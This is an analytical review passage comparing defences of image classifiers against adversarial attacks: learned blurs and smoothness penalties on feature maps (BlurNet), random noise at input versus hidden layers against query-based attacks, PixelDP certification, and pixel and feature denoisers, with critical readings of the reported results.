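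The order of the blur and the ReLU is also uncertain. CleverHans defines the convolution and the ReLU as separate layers, and Raju and Lipasti write only that they filtered the output of the first layer. They often call the maps "activations", which usually means values after the ReLU. If the blur came before the ReLU, the 3 × 3 blur on the maps was equivalent, apart from the borders, to averaging nine of the 25 pixels in a 5 × 5 window, so a near tie with the full 5 × 5 average would be unsurprising. If the blur came after the ReLU, the near tie suggests that the ReLU made little difference to these stickers.

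### Training the first layer to produce smooth maps

Because the fixed 5 × 5 blur reduced accuracy, Raju and Lipasti next trained networks to do the smoothing themselves. Each version adds a penalty, weighted by α, to the usual classification loss J.

One version keeps a separate filter layer after the first convolution but learns its weights. Every channel j gets its own filter Wⱼ, and training minimizes

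J + α Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖∞

The norm ‖Wⱼ‖∞ is the largest absolute weight in the filter. If nine weights must add up to one, the largest is smallest when all of them equal 1/9, which is a plain average. The penalty therefore favors a blur but does not guarantee one, because it doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. A filter of alternating positive and negative weights, which strengthens rapid changes, gets the same penalty as an average with weights of the same size.

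The other versions have no filter layer and rely on a penalty for rough maps during training. Total variation adds up the differences between neighboring cells of a map F:

TV(F) = Σ |F[i+1, j] − F[i, j]| + |F[i, j+1] − F[i, j]|

The penalty is the average of this sum over all images in the batch and all channels, multiplied by α. For a single row, the spike 0 0 6 0 0 has a total variation of 12. Spreading it to 0 2 2 2 0 lowers the total variation to 4. An edge, 0 0 6 6 6, has a total variation of 6, so the penalty is smaller for an edge than for a spike of the same height.

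Raju and Lipasti also tried two forms of Tikhonov regularization, a general method that penalizes the size of some transformed version of the data. In the high-frequency form, the transformation subtracts a moving average from the map, and the penalty is the length of the remainder:

‖F − average(F)‖₂

Subtracting a three-cell average from the spike 0 0 6 0 0 leaves a remainder of 0 −2 4 −2 0, whose length is 4.9. For the smoother row 0 2 2 2 0, the remainder's length is only 1.3.

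The pseudoinverse form starts from a matrix that computes differences between neighbors. Its pseudoinverse, the closest thing it has to an inverse, approximately undoes this by adding values up, so it acts as a low-pass filter. The penalty is the size of the map after elementwise multiplication by the pseudoinverse. It is hard to see why this should produce smoother maps, because elementwise multiplication only weights some cells more than others. Even if the pseudoinverse were applied as a filter, minimizing its output would suppress low frequencies and leave high ones unchanged.

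A low value for any of these penalties doesn't prove that the network has learned to smooth anything, because the network can also lower the penalty by scaling down its weights. Halving the first layer's weights and biases halves its maps, and with them the total variation and both Tikhonov penalties. The next layer can then double its weights, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The learned filters can shrink in the same way. The results below do show, however, that the penalties changed the networks in some way.

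The first layer's 8 × 8 kernels are large enough to include a 5 × 5 blur. If they learn one, the layer smooths the input as it computes the first feature maps, and the term "filter on the feature maps" describes only how the network was trained.

### White-box and adaptive attacks

Raju and Lipasti ran RP2 against the trained versions with full knowledge of each network. They tried all 17 wrong labels as targets and several values of λ, the weight that penalizes large perturbations. The choice of target affected the success rate far more than λ did. On the unprotected network, the average success rate was 49%, but the easiest target reached 90%. An attacker would pick the easiest target, so the table gives the highest rate.

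The last column gives the highest rate under the adaptive attacks. σ is the strength of the random noise in the two noise defenses.

| Defense | Accuracy on the test set | White-box attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | not tested |
| Learned 3 × 3 filter | 86.3% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Learned 5 × 5 filter | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Learned 7 × 7 filter | 87% | 30% | 20% |
| Total variation, α = 10⁻⁴ | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
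| Total variation, α = 10⁻⁵ | 82.3% | 30% | 25% |
| Tikhonov, high-frequency | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Tikhonov, pseudoinverse | 83.6% | 35% | 45% |
| Training on noisy images, σ = 0.3 | 85.6% | 25% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 85.6% | 22.5% | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 20% | 17.5–27.5% |

This table has no results for blurs on the input or for the fixed blurs on the feature maps, so only the transfer test compares the two depths. An attacker can compute gradients through a blur in either place, and such an attack might have erased or increased the advantage of the 5 × 5 blur on the maps.

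Raju and Lipasti nevertheless write that their results show that smoothing the maps is more effective than smoothing the input. For the trained networks, the pixel-level methods in that comparison add noise to the pixels rather than averaging them, so doing better than those methods is little evidence about where to put a blur. The advantage is also small at the best settings. Total variation let through seven of 40 attacks, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, let through nine, both at a test accuracy of 85.6%.

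The noise results also suggest that chance in training or in the attack had a large effect. With randomized smoothing, the highest attack success rate was 67.5% at σ = 0.1, 70% at σ = 0.2 and 22.5% at σ = 0.3. The average over all targets rose from 19% to 55% and then fell to 22.5%. There is no obvious reason for more noise to make the defense much weaker and then stronger again. If two similar training runs can differ this much, a ten-point gap between two defenses may be largely due to chance.

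#### Attacking a blur with slow waves

Against the learned filters, Raju and Lipasti restricted the perturbation to slow waves, which a low-pass filter lets through. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. The attacker transforms the masked stickers, sets all but the slowest waves to zero, and transforms the result back:

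inverse DCT( M_dim · DCT( M·δ ) )

Here M is the sticker mask and M_dim is a second mask that keeps a 16 × 16 block of low-frequency components by default. In the finished images, the pixels in the sticker area were closer in value to their neighbors.

This raised the highest success rate against the 5 × 5 filter from 47.5% to 75%, or from 19 to 30 images. It did not help against the 3 × 3 filter, which already let many fast waves through. Against the 7 × 7 filter, it did worse than the ordinary attack, at 20% compared with 30%. Raju and Lipasti then narrowed the block to 8 × 8 waves, which raised the rate to 35%. A real attacker would try all of these attacks and keep the best, which would give success rates of 55% against the 3 × 3 filter, 75% against the 5 × 5 and 35% against the 7 × 7.

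The jump to 75% is not due to the slow waves alone. Removing fast waves softens the edges of the stickers and spreads them over the surrounding pixels, and the formula does not apply the sticker mask again afterward. Raju and Lipasti acknowledge that their adaptive attacks go beyond what someone could do with stickers. For the 5 × 5 filter, the perturbation's length also rose from 0.19 to 0.54 times that of the image. An attack with slow waves, the original size limit and no spillover would show how much of the jump came from the frequencies.

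#### Attacking the smoothness penalties

For the networks trained with total variation or Tikhonov regularization, Raju and Lipasti added the same penalty to the attacker's objective. The attacker then looked for stickers that fool the network while keeping its first-layer maps smooth. The attack success rate against high-frequency Tikhonov regularization, the best defense under the ordinary attack, rose from 10% to 47.5%. Against total variation with α = 10⁻⁴, which Raju and Lipasti call "the truly robust model", it rose only from 17.5% to 20%, a difference of one image.

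That conclusion is too strong. These networks contain no filter and do not compute the penalty when they classify an image. An attacker therefore has no need to keep the maps smooth, and the extra term restricts the attack for no clear benefit. Against total variation, the restricted attack made almost as many images fail as the ordinary attack, with perturbations about a fifth as long (a relative length of 0.044, compared with 0.224). It might have made more images fail with larger perturbations. The 20% is the best result of two attacks, and a stronger one could exceed it.

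The Tikhonov result suggests the same thing. The ordinary white-box attack had access to every parameter but fooled the network on only four images, while the attack with the extra term fooled it on 19 with a smaller perturbation. If both attacks were confined to the sticker area, the ordinary one could in principle have found those 19 as well, so its optimization must have stalled. It may then have stalled on the total-variation network too. Repeating the attack from several random starting points, with more steps and a lower λ, would be a better test than adding the penalty.

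Raju and Lipasti also ran these penalty-based attacks on the adversarially trained network. The attack with total variation had a success rate of 27.5%, and the two with Tikhonov penalties had success rates of about 18% each. As a defense, total variation did slightly better than adversarial training against the same kind of attack, with eight images fooled compared with 11, and it had a higher test accuracy. Both Tikhonov defenses did much worse than adversarial training.

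### When the attacker can change every pixel

Raju and Lipasti also ran a norm-bounded attack, using ten steps of PGD to change each color value by at most 8/255. It succeeded on 100% of the images against every learned filter and smoothness penalty. They had expected this, because their defenses rely on the perturbation being confined to one area surrounded by clean neighbors.

These perturbations had a reported relative length between 0.44 and 0.53, which does not fit the stated limit. If pixels range from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can produce a relative length of 0.5 only on a nearly black image, with a root-mean-square brightness of about 0.06. Either the pixels were scaled differently or the attack was stronger than stated. The complete failure still helps interpret the sticker results, because it shows that an attacker with enough freedom can follow these networks'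 gradients.

### Other networks and other stickers

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found LISA-CNN significantly more susceptible to attack than more general-purpose architectures. The study recommends testing attacks on a broader range of networks. The same advice applies to defenses, because a blur may help less in a network that already handles stickers better. Raju and Lipasti also left tests against other physical attacks to future work.

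Kernels of the same size would also cover different widths in some other common networks, including ResNet-50, whose first layer has a stride of two too.

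## Random noise at the input and at hidden layers

Small random noise hinders an attacker who is still searching for a perturbation by querying the model, because it slightly alters every output. It does not remove a perturbation already in the image, as a blur is meant to. A defender can add the noise to the pixels or to the output of a hidden layer. The main comparison of these two placements adjusts the noise until both versions lose about the same clean accuracy, which the BlurNet experiment did not do.

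### Why small noise misleads the attacker

A score-based attacker sees the model's score for every class, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. The score-based attacker usually tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and succeeds when the margin falls below zero. The Square attack and NES both depend on the difference between the model's outputs on two queries. The Square attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the margin falls. NES estimates the gradient by adding small random patterns and measuring how the margin changes.

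In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, this gave the margin a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the difference between the margins from two queries has a standard deviation of about 0.057. If a change to the image lowers the true margin by 0.01, the attacker will see it rise 43% of the time, assuming that the noise in the margin is also Gaussian. For a change that lowers it by 0.1, the error rate is only 4%. Query-based attacks advance in small steps, so noise that an ordinary user would hardly notice disrupts them. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.5%, while the average success rate of six attacks with 20,000 queries each fell from 87.9% to 10.0%.

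Decision-based attacks have a similar problem because they search close to the boundary between two classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the noise changed the model's label 2% of the time on clean images and about a quarter of the time on the attackers' queries.

The obvious countermeasure is to take larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed input noise of size ν against an attacker with steps of size μ. They found an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with

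(ν/μ + 0.71)²

Noise as large as the attacker's step raises this bound about sixfold, and noise ten times as large raises it about 230-fold. An upper bound can't prove that the attack needs that many queries, but the experimental results mostly followed the ratio of noise to step size. With ν and μ both at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Very large steps also hurt the attacker, because they make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

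### The theorem for hidden layers

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, extended the analysis to noise inside the network. They split the network into the layers h before the noise and the layers g after it. Each query gets fresh Gaussian noise δ, with variance ν, on the output of h. The attacker proposes a random change u to the pixels, with variance μ. (In this theorem, ν and μ are variances, whereas Qin and colleagues use them for standard deviations.)

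The proof relies on a linear approximation, which treats the network as a straight line near the current image. If L is the margin, the difference between the attacker's two answers is then

∇ₓL · u + ∇ₕL · (δ₁ − δ₂)

The gradient ∇ₓL describes how the margin responds to the pixels, and ∇ₕL how it responds to the hidden features. The attacker wants to know the sign of the first term, whose variance is μ‖∇ₓL‖². The second term is the defender's noise, with variance 2ν‖∇ₕL‖². Dividing the second variance by the first gives

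R = (2ν/μ) · (‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖²)

According to the theorem, the probability that the attacker makes the wrong choice rises with arctan(−1/√R). For two independent Gaussian terms the probability itself is easy to work out:

P(wrong choice) = arctan(√R) / π

It is 3% for R = 0.01, 25% for R = 1 and 40% for R = 9. It cannot exceed 50%, at which point the attacker does no better than random guessing.

When noise is added to the pixels, h leaves the image unchanged, so the two gradients are equal and R = 2ν/μ. Adding noise at a hidden layer instead can make R larger, because of the ratio of the gradient norms. A larger R is not an advantage by itself, because the noise also disturbs the margins of clean images, and a defender could get the same effect by adding more noise to the pixels.

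Adding noise at a hidden layer is better than adding it at the input only if the hidden layer distributes the noise better across images. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 1 and an easy one a margin of 4, and one unit of pixel noise moves either margin by 1. With noise of 0.4, the network mislabels the hard image in 0.6% of its answers, which is the highest rate the defender will accept. Now suppose one unit of noise at a hidden layer also moves the hard image's margin by 1, but moves the easy image's margin by 4. Noise of 0.4 at that layer leaves the hard image's error rate unchanged. The easy image's margin now varies by 1.6 instead of 0.4, but its error rate is still only 0.6%. An attacker whose steps typically change the easy image's margin by 1 would make the wrong choice 37% of the time, up from 16% with pixel noise.

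Nguyen and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG19 on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they estimated how much noise would lower clean accuracy by 1% and how strongly that noise would disturb the margins. By this estimate, noise in the first few layers disturbs the margins about as much as input noise, and noise in deeper layers disturbs them more. The ratio of hidden to input gradients also rose after one step toward an adversarial example, so feature noise may confuse the attack more as it proceeds.

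The approximation is most accurate when the noise and steps are small, because few ReLUs then switch on or off. The theorem also assumes Gaussian patterns, but the Square attack changes whole squares of pixels.

### Results at similar clean accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues tested both placements on 1,000 images per experiment, with the noise set to lower clean accuracy by about 1% or 2%. The table shows the ImageNet results at the 2% setting. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack, here the Square attack with 10,000 queries. Without noise, robust accuracy was at most 0.2% for every network. DeiT is another vision transformer.

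| Network | Clean accuracy, no noise | Clean accuracy, input noise | Clean accuracy, feature noise | Robust accuracy, input noise | Robust accuracy, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet50 | 80.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ViT | 79.2% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 82.0% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Feature noise did better on all four networks, but mostly by small amounts. If we treat the two tests as independent samples of 1,000 images, only the gap for VGG19 is larger than chance would easily explain. The 1% setting supports the VGG19 result, since feature noise there gave 72.7% clean accuracy and 21.6% robust accuracy, both higher than input noise achieved at the 2% setting.

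ResNet50 showed the opposite result at the 1% setting, with a robust accuracy of 39.5% for input noise and 36.0% for feature noise. However, input noise had lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and feature noise by only 0.7, so the input noise was probably stronger. Input noise also did one or two points better against NES on every network except VGG19 at the 2% setting.

On CIFAR-10, feature noise had a much larger advantage over input noise on VGG19 than on the other three networks, where the gap was four points or less. Both versions of VGG19 had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, but robust accuracy against the Square attack was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise. VGG19 is the only one of the four without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This might explain the difference, but VGG19 differs from the others in many ways, and the experiments do not isolate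 the cause.

The attacker can also vary the size of the squares. Feature noise still performed better at all four sizes tested on VGG19 and ViT. Robust accuracy was not highest for the smallest squares, although the formula implies that it should be.

Qin and colleagues compared input noise with Parametric Noise Injection, which learns how much noise to add inside the network during adversarial training. An adversarially trained network with input noise had almost the same clean accuracy as one with Parametric Noise Injection (87.4%, compared with 87.2%), and all seven attacks failed against it more often. The Square attack failed on 73% of images with input noise and 61% with the learned noise. This is weak evidence about where to add noise, because the two networks had different adversarial training. Even without noise, the Square attack failed half the time against the network used with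 input noise.

### When the attacker averages the answers

An attacker who knows about the noise can send each image M times and average the outputs, which divides the variance of the noise, and therefore R, by M. If R is 9, averaging ten outputs reduces the error rate from 40% to 24%. If R is 100, the error rate only falls from 47% to 40%. A placement with a larger R therefore resists averaging better, even when both placements start with error rates close to 50%.

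On VGG19 with CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers per image within the same total of 10,000 queries lowered robust accuracy under the Square attack from 27.1% to 3.2% for input noise and from 58.4% to 23.1% for feature noise. On ResNet50, the corresponding attack left robust accuracy at 13.3% for input noise and 21.1% for feature noise. Feature noise is better on both networks, but averaging still lets the attacker fool them on more than three quarters of the images.

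Averaging leaves an attack fewer steps when the total number of queries is fixed, so it does not help every attack. In tests by Qin and colleagues, averaging reduced the Square attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%, but NES did slightly worse with it on ImageNet.

Byun and colleagues argue that averaging has a more basic limit, because the average of the noisy outputs differs from the noise-free output. Their example is a function that sums the squares of its inputs. Noise with variance σ² on each of d inputs raises the function's average output by dσ², which is about 15 for an ImageNet-sized image and σ = 0.01. This increase is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another. In a real network the error varies from image to image, but the attacker has to fool the noisy network, and the average output describes that network's behavior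 better than the noise-free output does.

Their own results also show that averaging works if the attacker has enough queries. They tested a decision-based attack that repeats each query and takes the most common label. With 10,000 queries, it did worse than the ordinary attack. With 200,000 queries, the version that repeated each query 20 times succeeded on 46.6% of images, compared with 31.0% for the ordinary attack.

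An attacker can get around the noise more directly by using gradients from another source. Byun and colleagues found that input noise alone was not effective against an attack that took gradients from substitute models and refined the perturbation with queries. They had expected this because the noise interferes only with what the attacker learns from queries.

### Where feature noise loses

Input noise worked better than feature noise against SignFlip, a decision-based attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation. On VGG19 with CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, and clean accuracy was about 93.4% for both. On ResNet50, input noise gave higher robust accuracy (85.5% versus 82.5%) and higher clean accuracy.

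The linear approximation does not predict this reversal. Under the approximation, the defense against decision-based attacks also depends on how strongly the noise disturbs the margin, so a placement that works better against the Square attack should usually work better against SignFlip too. Because of the reversal, a defender can't choose a placement from score-based tests alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also added the same amount of noise to one layer at a time. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, together with the average norm of the margin's gradient at that layer. SignHunt is a score-based attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient.

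| Network | Layer | Square | NES | SignHunt | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1 | 56.7% | 87.8% | 21.5% | 1.32 |
| VGG19 | 4 | 52.5% | 84.2% | 18.7% | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 12 | 63.0% | 89.7% | 29.4% | 2.51 |
| VGG19 | 15 | 50.6% | 87.7% | 37.4% | 1.71 |
| ViT | 1 | 77.3% | 94.8% | 26.1% | 0.62 |
| ViT | 4 | 75.3% | 94.4% | 28.0% | 0.46 |
| ViT | 8 | 65.8% | 91.6% | 26.9% | 0.32 |
| ViT | 11 | 48.3% | 86.5% | 23.1% | 0.21 |

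The effect of depth depends on the model and the attack. In the ViT, noise at deeper layers gives less protection against the Square attack, whereas in VGG19 the best of the four layers tested is layer 12. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness rises with the gradient norm, but layer 15 of VGG19 has the second-largest norm and the worst result against the Square attack, though it has the best result against SignHunt.

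This table compares layers at equal noise rather than equal clean accuracy, so it is a poor basis for choosing a layer. The same noise moves the margin about three times as much at layer 1 of the ViT as at layer 11, so a defender could probably add much more noise at layer 11 for the same loss of accuracy.

### Changing the scores instead

A defender can also change the network's final scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared noise on the pixels with noise on the final scores. The paper lists randomized feature defense among its baselines but does not include it in the results tables, so it does not compare input noise with noise at a hidden layer.

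Input noise was the better defense in some tests and score noise in others. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 81% of images with input noise and 64% with score noise. On ImageNet, with a ViT, SignHunt succeeded on 38% with input noise and 81% with score noise, although score noise reduced clean accuracy more (by 1.8%, compared with 0.2%).

Javeri and colleagues propose a defense that involves no randomness. It changes the scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction, without changing the top label. Averaging, which removes random errors, does not remove this bias. In their test on the ViT, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30% of images. However, the ordinary Square attack had succeeded on 34%, so the adaptive attacks were probably not well suited to this defense.

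A defense that keeps the top label unchanged gives a decision-based attacker, who sees only that label, exactly the same answers as before. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which multiplies the scores by a random factor, acknowledges this limit. Noise on the pixels or features can change the label, so it also disrupts decision-based attacks, but for the same reason it lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

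### PixelDP and the sensitivity of earlier layers

All of these defenses rely on denying the attacker a precise answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) instead introduces PixelDP, a method that uses noise to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, whatever the attacker knows.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of adding noise to a calculation so that its output reveals little about any one person's data. In PixelDP, pixels take the place of people. In the simplest version, changing the image by a distance of at most 1 may change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. The same limit applies to the average score of each class. If the top class has an average score of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the attacker can at most lower the first to p₁/e^ε and raise the second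 to p₂·e^ε. The label is therefore safe if

p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂

With average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, this holds if ε is below 0.69. Making the perturbation κ times as large multiplies ε by κ.

The noise can enter at the pixels or at a hidden layer. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) writes the two versions as

x + Lap(Δₓ/ε) and h + Lap(Δₕ/ε)

Lap stands for noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The value in brackets sets the scale of the noise. Δ is the sensitivity, the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause at the point where the noise is added.

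Δₕ, the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, has to be bounded because those layers may amplify the attack. If the first layer's outputs grow by a factor of 100, a fixed amount of noise added to them is 100 times weaker relative to the attack. PixelDP compensates by scaling the noise with Δₕ, which also grows by a factor of 100. BlurNet's smoothness penalties had a similar weakness, since a network can rescale one layer and undo the change in the next.

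For noise added to the pixels, Δ follows directly from the permitted perturbation. For noise added after the first convolution, Δ can be calculated from the convolution's weights. Deeper in the network, a simple bound is the product of each layer's maximum amplification, so ten layers that can each at most double a distance give a bound of 1,024. The real amplification may be far smaller, but the proof requires a bound that always holds.

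Any computation can follow the noise layer, because further processing of a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore allow the noise layer anywhere in the network, as long as no skip connection bypasses it and carries the perturbation to later layers without noise. In a ResNet, the noise can be added after the first convolution but not inside a block that has a skip connection.

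Adding the noise after a linear first layer instead of at the input does not reduce the amount needed. Suppose a layer has two outputs, the first equal to three times the first pixel and the second equal to the second pixel. Pixel noise of size 1 becomes noise of size 3 in the first output and 1 in the second. The layer's sensitivity is 3, so noise added after it must have size 3 in both outputs, which is three times as much in the second output as pixel noise would produce. With Gaussian noise and a limit on the L2 length of the perturbation, noise added after a linear layer is always at least as large as the noise that pixel noise would produce there. Adding the noise later does save some computation, because PixelDP averages over many draws of the noise and the layers before the noise run only once.

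That averaging would defeat the purpose of the small-noise defenses because, as Qin and colleagues point out, it helps the attacker estimate the gradient more accurately. PixelDP can use it because its proof assumes an attacker with full knowledge. Its successor, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), improved the analysis without using differential privacy.

The guarantee covers small changes to the whole image much better than it covers patches. With average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and Laplace noise of scale 0.25 on the pixels, it holds as long as the changes to all color values add up to less than 0.17. A white 32 × 32 patch on a black background changes 3,072 color values by 1 each, for a total of 3,072.

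## Denoisers that clean pixels and denoisers that clean features

A trained denoiser learns from examples which changes to undo, whereas a fixed blur treats every image the same way, attacked or not. Defenders can train a denoiser to clean either the pixels or the feature maps. Much of this work began with the observation that a perturbation too faint to see in the image can become large in the network's last layers.

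### How a faint perturbation grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each layer l, they compared the features f_l of an altered image x* with those of the clean image x:

E_l = ‖f_l(x*) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

The bars stand for the sum of absolute values. Because of the division, scaling a layer's whole output up or down does not change E. Liao and colleagues averaged E over 30 images in which each color value had changed by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. In the top layer, the adversarial perturbation was far larger than Gaussian noise.

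For example, suppose a unit adds up 100 pixels, half with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of −1, and each pixel changes by 1. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 10. An attacker who raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others shifts it by 100. The gradient lets the attacker find changes that add up like this through many layers.

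Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, showed the same effect in pictures of feature maps. In the middle layers of a ResNet-50, the maps of a clean image were active mainly on the object, while those of the attacked image were also active across the background. They did not measure this noise, because adding a denoising block and retraining the network changes the size and distribution of all its features.

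If later layers amplify whatever remains of a perturbation, removing most of it may achieve little. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* by erasing known parts of perturbations, which a real defender could not do. They used 10,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-152 with a clean accuracy of 79%. One of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. With the perturbation limited to 8/255, erasing a random 80% of it raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

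They also split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency and three high-frequency bands. At 8/255, accuracy was 2% after removing the low band and 0% after removing any one of the high bands. Removing all three high bands was not enough either, which counts against using a low-pass filter as a defense. Accuracy reached 70% only when they removed the low band and two of the high ones.

### Cleaning pixels to restore features

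Liao and colleagues put their denoiser in front of the classifier, where it edits pixels. It is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to coarse maps and enlarges them again, with links that carry fine detail across. Its output is an estimate of the perturbation, which the defense subtracts from the image. They trained several versions of this one network with different losses. The pixel-guided version minimizes the distance between the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x:

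‖x̂ − x‖

The other versions run both images through the fixed classifier and compare what comes out at layer l:

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

Here l is either the last convolutional layer or the logits, which are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Another version uses the classifier's ordinary loss on the correct label. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The attacks are FGSM and a four-step version of it, with each pixel changed by at most 4 or 16 on the 0–255 scale.

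| Training target of the denoiser | Clean | Attack on Inception v3, limit 4 | Attack on Inception v3, limit 16 | Attack on Inception v4, limit 4 | Attack on Inception v4, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
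| Correct label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Computing the denoiser's loss on logits instead of pixels, with the filter in the same place, raised accuracy under the strongest attack on Inception v3 by 55 points. So a denoiser can benefit from deep features without operating on them, and this result is not evidence that a filter works better inside the network.

At the limit of 16, the pixel-guided denoiser cut the average distance to the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, as it was trained to do, but the classifier did slightly worse than with no denoiser. A plain autoencoder without the U-Net's links left images more than twice as far from the originals, yet the classifier's accuracy was 36.7%, compared with 13.8% with the U-Net. The autoencoder also lowered accuracy on clean images to 58.3%. Pixel distance is therefore a poor measure of how well a denoiser protects a classifier.

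The logit-guided denoiser's output was farther from the clean image in pixel values than the attacked image was, but the features it produced in the top layer were much closer to the clean ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation.

These results are little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box", but they note in a footnote that the attacker ignores the denoiser, so in this report's terms they are transfer attacks. An attacker with full access to the defense could compute exact gradients through the U-Net. The training set also contained the same kinds of attack on the same classifier.

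Stronger transfer attacks also sharply lowered the denoiser's accuracy. A version of it won the defense track of a 2017 competition run by Google Brain. Xie and colleagues later tested the winning entry against the competition's five best attacks, with a perturbation limit of 32, and counted an image as correct only if the defense withstood all five. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. The test was harsh, since a limit of 32 is twice what the denoiser had seen in training.

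### Denoising blocks inside the network

Xie and colleagues moved the denoiser into the classifier. Their block denoises the feature maps, applies a 1 × 1 convolution that mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the block's input through a skip connection.

They tried four kinds of operation:

- A mean filter averages the 3 × 3 cells around each position.
- A median filter takes the middle value of those cells.
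- A bilateral filter also averages nearby cells, but gives more weight to cells with similar features.
- Non-local means does this over the entire map.

The skip connection means that the block dilutes noise instead of deleting it. Take a row of cells with one corrupted value:

2 2 9 2 2

A median filter changes every value in the row to 2. If the 1 × 1 convolution multiplies by 1, the block adds these twos to its input and outputs 4 4 11 4 4. The corrupted cell was 4.5 times as large as its neighbors and is now 2.75 times as large. With a multiplier of 3, the ratio falls to 1.9. Training sets this multiplier, which determines how strongly the block filters.

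The "Gaussian" form of non-local means computes its weights in the same way as an attention layer, so a sticker might draw most of the weight to itself, as in the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues. Xie and colleagues tested only norm-bounded attacks.

#### How much the blocks add to adversarial training

The paper's main result is 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 16, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. The denoising blocks account for only 3.2 points of that improvement. Xie and colleagues trained all of these networks on adversarial examples, and the same ResNet-152 reached 52.5% without the blocks.

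| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four non-local blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks also raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points. The 2,000-step attack lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both networks, 23.1 points in the plain one and 22.7 in the one with blocks. The blocks may therefore have helped the network learn from adversarial examples in general, rather than removing much of the perturbation. Without adversarial training, the blocks changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues do not report the accuracy of these normally trained networks under attack, so the blocks' effect on robustness without adversarial training is unknown.

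The attacks in the table target a randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task and would probably reduce both networks' accuracy further.

#### Which operation, and where

A block adds parameters as well as a filter, so Xie and colleagues also tested a "null" block with only the 1 × 1 convolution and the skip connection. Under white-box PGD with up to 100 steps, every denoising operation beat the null block. Under the five competition attacks, only the non-local versions clearly did:

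| Blocks added to ResNet-152 | Accuracy under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four mean, median or bilateral blocks | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four non-local blocks | 46.2–46.4% |
| Non-local blocks after every residual block | 49.5% |

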